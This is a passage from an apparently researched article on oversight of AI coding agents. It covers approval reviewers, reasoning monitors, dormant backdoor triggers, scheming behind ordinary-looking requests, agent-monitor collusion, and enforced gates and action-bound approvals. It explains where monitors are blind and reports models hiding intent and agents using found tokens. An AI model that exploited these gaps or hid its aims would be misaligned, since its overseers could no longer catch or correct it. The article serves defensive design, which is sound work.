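Anthropic's reviewer model now receives some facts of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a code repository, it gets the repository's current status. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted because, as Anthropic notes, the same push can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. A monitor could also look up who owns a computing job before the agent cancels it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer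 may still allow risky actions when it lacks such context or when the user's intent is unclear.

Extra information cannot reduce the distance, but a model may fail to use it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models as monitors of an assistant that serves several customers. The assistant stated a personal detail, and the monitor had to decide whether it belonged to another customer. When the detail could have belonged to either customer, the distance was 0 and the models were right about half the time, which is the best possible. When the detail was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the distance was 1. In these cases a 20-line program made no mistakes, but the models averaged only 60.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

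In another run, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, though this instruction made no difference where the distance was 0. Six of the models also received the customer's true record. They scored 68.2% with the record alone and 100% when they also had a rule for comparing it with the answer. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may use the information better. Still, the result suggests that a designer who adds context to a monitor should also tell the monitor how to use it.

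The distance also depends on the attacker. An attacker who learns which requests pass can make harmful ones resemble them. This is easier if the baseline is contaminated, because past attacks then count as normal. A distance measured on earlier attacks may therefore be too high for later ones.

### Actions that never produce a request

A monitor of approval requests misses any harmful action that needs no approval. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer checked none of them. If half of a manipulated agent's harmful actions needed no approval, a reviewer that caught 83% of harmful requests would stop only about 42% of all the harmful actions.

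The sandbox limits the harm an unreviewed action can do outside it but does not protect its contents. An agent can still delete work in the project folder or change code so that it does damage when someone runs it elsewhere. Anthropic relies on version control for these edits, but that helps only if someone reads the changes before the code is used, and it does not help with untracked files.

A designer can also require approval for particular files inside the boundary. Claude Code has a list of protected paths, and according to Anthropic it never automatically approves changes to them unless the user has started a session that allows permission prompts to be bypassed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the programs that surround a model, includes a test in which the tester tries to write to each protected path with every tool and in every mode, and the program should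 refuse each time.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Chu describes "dormant" attacks, in which someone plants a behaviour in a model during training, or in a component the agent depends on. The behaviour stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs, which may take thousands of sessions and may never happen during testing. Until then, the agent makes the same requests as an unaltered one, so months of normal behaviour are little evidence that the agent is safe.

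A behaviour planted in training is in the model's weights, the numbers the model learned, so searching the agent's stored memory would not reveal it. Chu cites research by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove planted triggers. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger.

When the trigger occurs, the agent still has to act. If it asks to send a file to an unknown address, the monitor can refuse, whatever caused the request. Chu argues more generally that a defence limited to one part of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the attack changes nothing the defence reads, but a harmful approval request would change what the monitor reads. The proof therefore rules out an approval monitor finding a dormant behaviour in advance, but does not rule out it catching the resulting request.

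An operator can reduce the risk earlier by verifying where models and components come from, and should keep monitoring agents that have a long clean record. There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that wait for a trigger, and no defence that addressed them at the point where agents call tools.

### Ordinary requests with a concealed aim

A model might also hide its aim and choose requests that an honest agent would make. Researchers call this scheming when it is strategic. OpenAI says nobody should rely on Auto-review to protect against it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that such a model may make a request that looks benign or keep the harmful work inside the sandbox. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting).

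Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an agent's private reasoning to the reviewer that decides on approvals, so a separate system would have to monitor it.

Both companies treat the two kinds of monitoring as complementary because they fail in different cases. The approval monitor can refuse a request to upload passwords even if the model hides its reasoning, while a reasoning monitor can catch an ordinary-looking request if the reasoning reveals a harmful purpose. Suppose harmful and harmless requests look identical, but the reasoning reveals a harmful aim in 60% of the harmful cases and never suggests one in the harmless cases. The distance between harmful and harmless cases is then 0 for the approval monitor and at least 0.6 for the reasoning monitor.

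OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning may be "far more effective" than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. However, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for bad thoughts did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intent. Training a model to avoid the monitor's alerts could therefore remove the information the monitor relies on.

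OpenAI's reasoning monitor for its internal coding agents has also run too late to replace an approval step, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster checks could eventually run before the agent acts. Over five months, no real conversation reached the monitor's highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming. This is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected scheming. It flagged everything that employees themselves had reported, but employees are unlikely to have noticed a well-concealed aim.

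### A reviewer with the same weaknesses

Codex's reviewer is a Codex agent, and Anthropic's reviewer is a Claude model. If a misleading text or an unclear instruction causes the agent to make a mistake, a similar model may make the same mistake when it reviews the request. A likely example is misreading what the user consented to, because both models have to interpret the same vague message. In OpenAI's red-teaming, people and automated systems attacked the Codex reviewer and found cases where it could be misled into approving commands.

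Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of a second reviewer. Two reviewers that each missed 17% of harmful requests would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but still 17% if they had exactly the same blind spots.

Xu discovered by accident that two leading models had missed the same flaw. They checked an early version of the multi-customer test and approved all 40 of its scenarios. A simple statistical test then showed that the wrong customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have guessed the answer from that alone. Fixing the flaw overturned three of the paper's findings.

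Using a different model as the monitor may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Agent Knew*, the open-weight model gpt-oss was barely better than a placebo control at detecting its own unauthorised actions, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.76. Qwen3.8 reached 0.86 when monitoring the same agent. But Gemma-4 scored 0.96 when monitoring itself, so a model can sometimes monitor itself well.

Marcus Williams, who works on OpenAI's internal monitoring, agrees that collusion between an agent and its monitor is a concern OpenAI needs to measure. Williams favours using the most powerful models as the main monitors, and says OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. Anthropic instead withholds tool outputs from its approval reviewer. This protects the reviewer from text planted in them, but not from an ambiguous user message, because both the agent and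 the reviewer receive it.

### Limits that do not depend on spotting an attack

Some protections work even when a harmful request looks ordinary. The simplest is to give the agent fewer privileges. An agent that repairs a crash on a developer's computer does not need the passwords for the live system, and it can't leak them if it has no access to them.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns every agent to a tier with a fixed list of tools. An agent that explores or reviews code can read and search files but cannot edit them or run shell commands. An agent that writes documentation can change files only in declared folders. If an agent's configuration breaks these rules, installation fails, so the agent never starts with too much access. The design is weaker for agents that need a shell, because some of their restrictions are written instructions that the model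 could ignore.

A tighter sandbox protects the user in the same way, but a user who only wants fewer prompts can lose this protection. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found that, among the programs it tested, those with a fully permissive mode removed the sandbox along with the approval requests. One click then lets any planted instruction run with the user's full permissions. The paper describes a safer mode that skips the requests but keeps the sandbox and the firm refusals. Some legitimate tools will fail in this mode and need approval to run again.

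### Written instructions and an enforced gate

Many teams put their prohibitions in a rules file that the agent reads when it starts work. According to Anthropic, such instructions influence what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tries to measure how much protection such a file gives compared with an enforced gate.

The file was one page of 278 words, with an added rule for each security test. Three coding agents faced four temptations: a forbidden route after their request through the permitted one was denied, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a recommendation to install an invented package. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. For the first three temptations, he placed a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate was a simple filter with a list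 of forbidden requests, and it used no model to make decisions.

Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used the agent OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The gate blocked all 11 requests. In a third condition, with no gate and a neutral file that contained no checkable rules, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused some of them.

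These results do not show whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour. Dhuri had planned to run agents with the rules file and agents with no file both behind the gate and without it, but because of an error in the experiment's script, both groups ran only behind the gate. The four hypotheses about the temptations could not be judged, because each had only 15 runs per condition and the plan required at least 20. Dhuri labels three other hypotheses, on code quality and test results, inconclusive. The results supported only a minor prediction about one agent's costs.

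The gate's perfect record is also less impressive because Dhuri knew in advance which requests to list. Dhuri acknowledges that a gate stops only the requests on its list.

The study does show how differently agents can read the same rule. Under the file's rule, agents had to require a unique key on any request that a caller might repeat, so that a payment could not go through twice. Codex applied this to parts of the program where the task did not require it. It scored 99.0% on hidden tests when it had no rules file, but only 67.7% when it had one. For each of the other three agents, the difference was under 2.5 points. One result also suggests that a written rule can help. In all 5 relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so once, and the gate blocked it.

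Dhuri cites stronger evidence for enforcement from ContextCov, a system that turns the instructions in a rules file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the agent had the same rules only in its prompt.

### Refusals that no approval can override

An enforced rule can still fail if a later approval cancels it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) avoids this by making any denial final. Each rule can deny a call, approve it or leave it alone, and an approval counts only if no rule denies the call. One rule, for example, stops an agent from reading the script that will grade its work. Because the rules can only narrow what the surrounding program already permits, adding one never gives the agent more access.

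Claude Code's deny rules work similarly. They take effect before the reviewer model runs, and Anthropic states that they also apply in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule, so an organisation can't forbid a whole category and then make exceptions within it. The organisation's managed settings also take priority over a developer's own, including options typed when starting the program.

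The user's consent cannot override Anthropic's "hard deny" rules, but the reviewer model has to apply them. A developer can add to the organisation's list but not remove anything from it. The reviewer also ignores any auto mode settings stored in the project folder because, Anthropic explains, a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions. A hard deny rule prevents mistakes about consent, but the reviewer can still fail to notice that a command sends data out and so falls under the rule. A deny rule that ordinary software matches against the command doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it covers only the commands its author thought of.

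### Tying an approval to one exact action

All these checks work only if the action that runs is the one a reviewer approved. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) identifies "checked once, trusted forever" as a root cause of security failures. Something passes a check and then changes, but the program still relies on the old result.

Under European payment rules, the code that authorises a payment is valid only for the amount and recipient that the payer was shown. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same principle to agents. They argue that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. In four of the eight agent systems where they could test this, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

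The ASU system places a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway converts the agent's proposed call into a standard description, creates the approval screen from it, and marks any explanation from the agent as untrusted. The user's phone signs a digital fingerprint of the description. The gateway then runs only the stored call, and the approval expires after one use. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack cases adapted from AgentDojo, ASU stopped every attempt to use an approval for a different action or reuse it. Approvals that were not tied to the action allowed these attempts every time.

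Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description of the request and 98% when they read the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The study had no human participants, so the improvement for people could be smaller. Showing requests on a separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the user's own computer.

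*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that use a web browser. The check records the recipient and amount the person approved and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If anything differs, the check stops the action and the person has to decide again.

Approval for a command that runs a script should cover the file's contents as well as the command's text. An approval tied only to the words `python3 setup.py` would remain valid if the script changed afterwards. Covering the contents guarantees only that the same script runs, and the reviewer may have misjudged what it does. Kodathala and colleagues found that flooding a simulated tired user with requests still obtained approval in 45% to 60% of attempts, despite ASU's limits on volume. Their gateway also cannot stop an action that the policy allows without approval.
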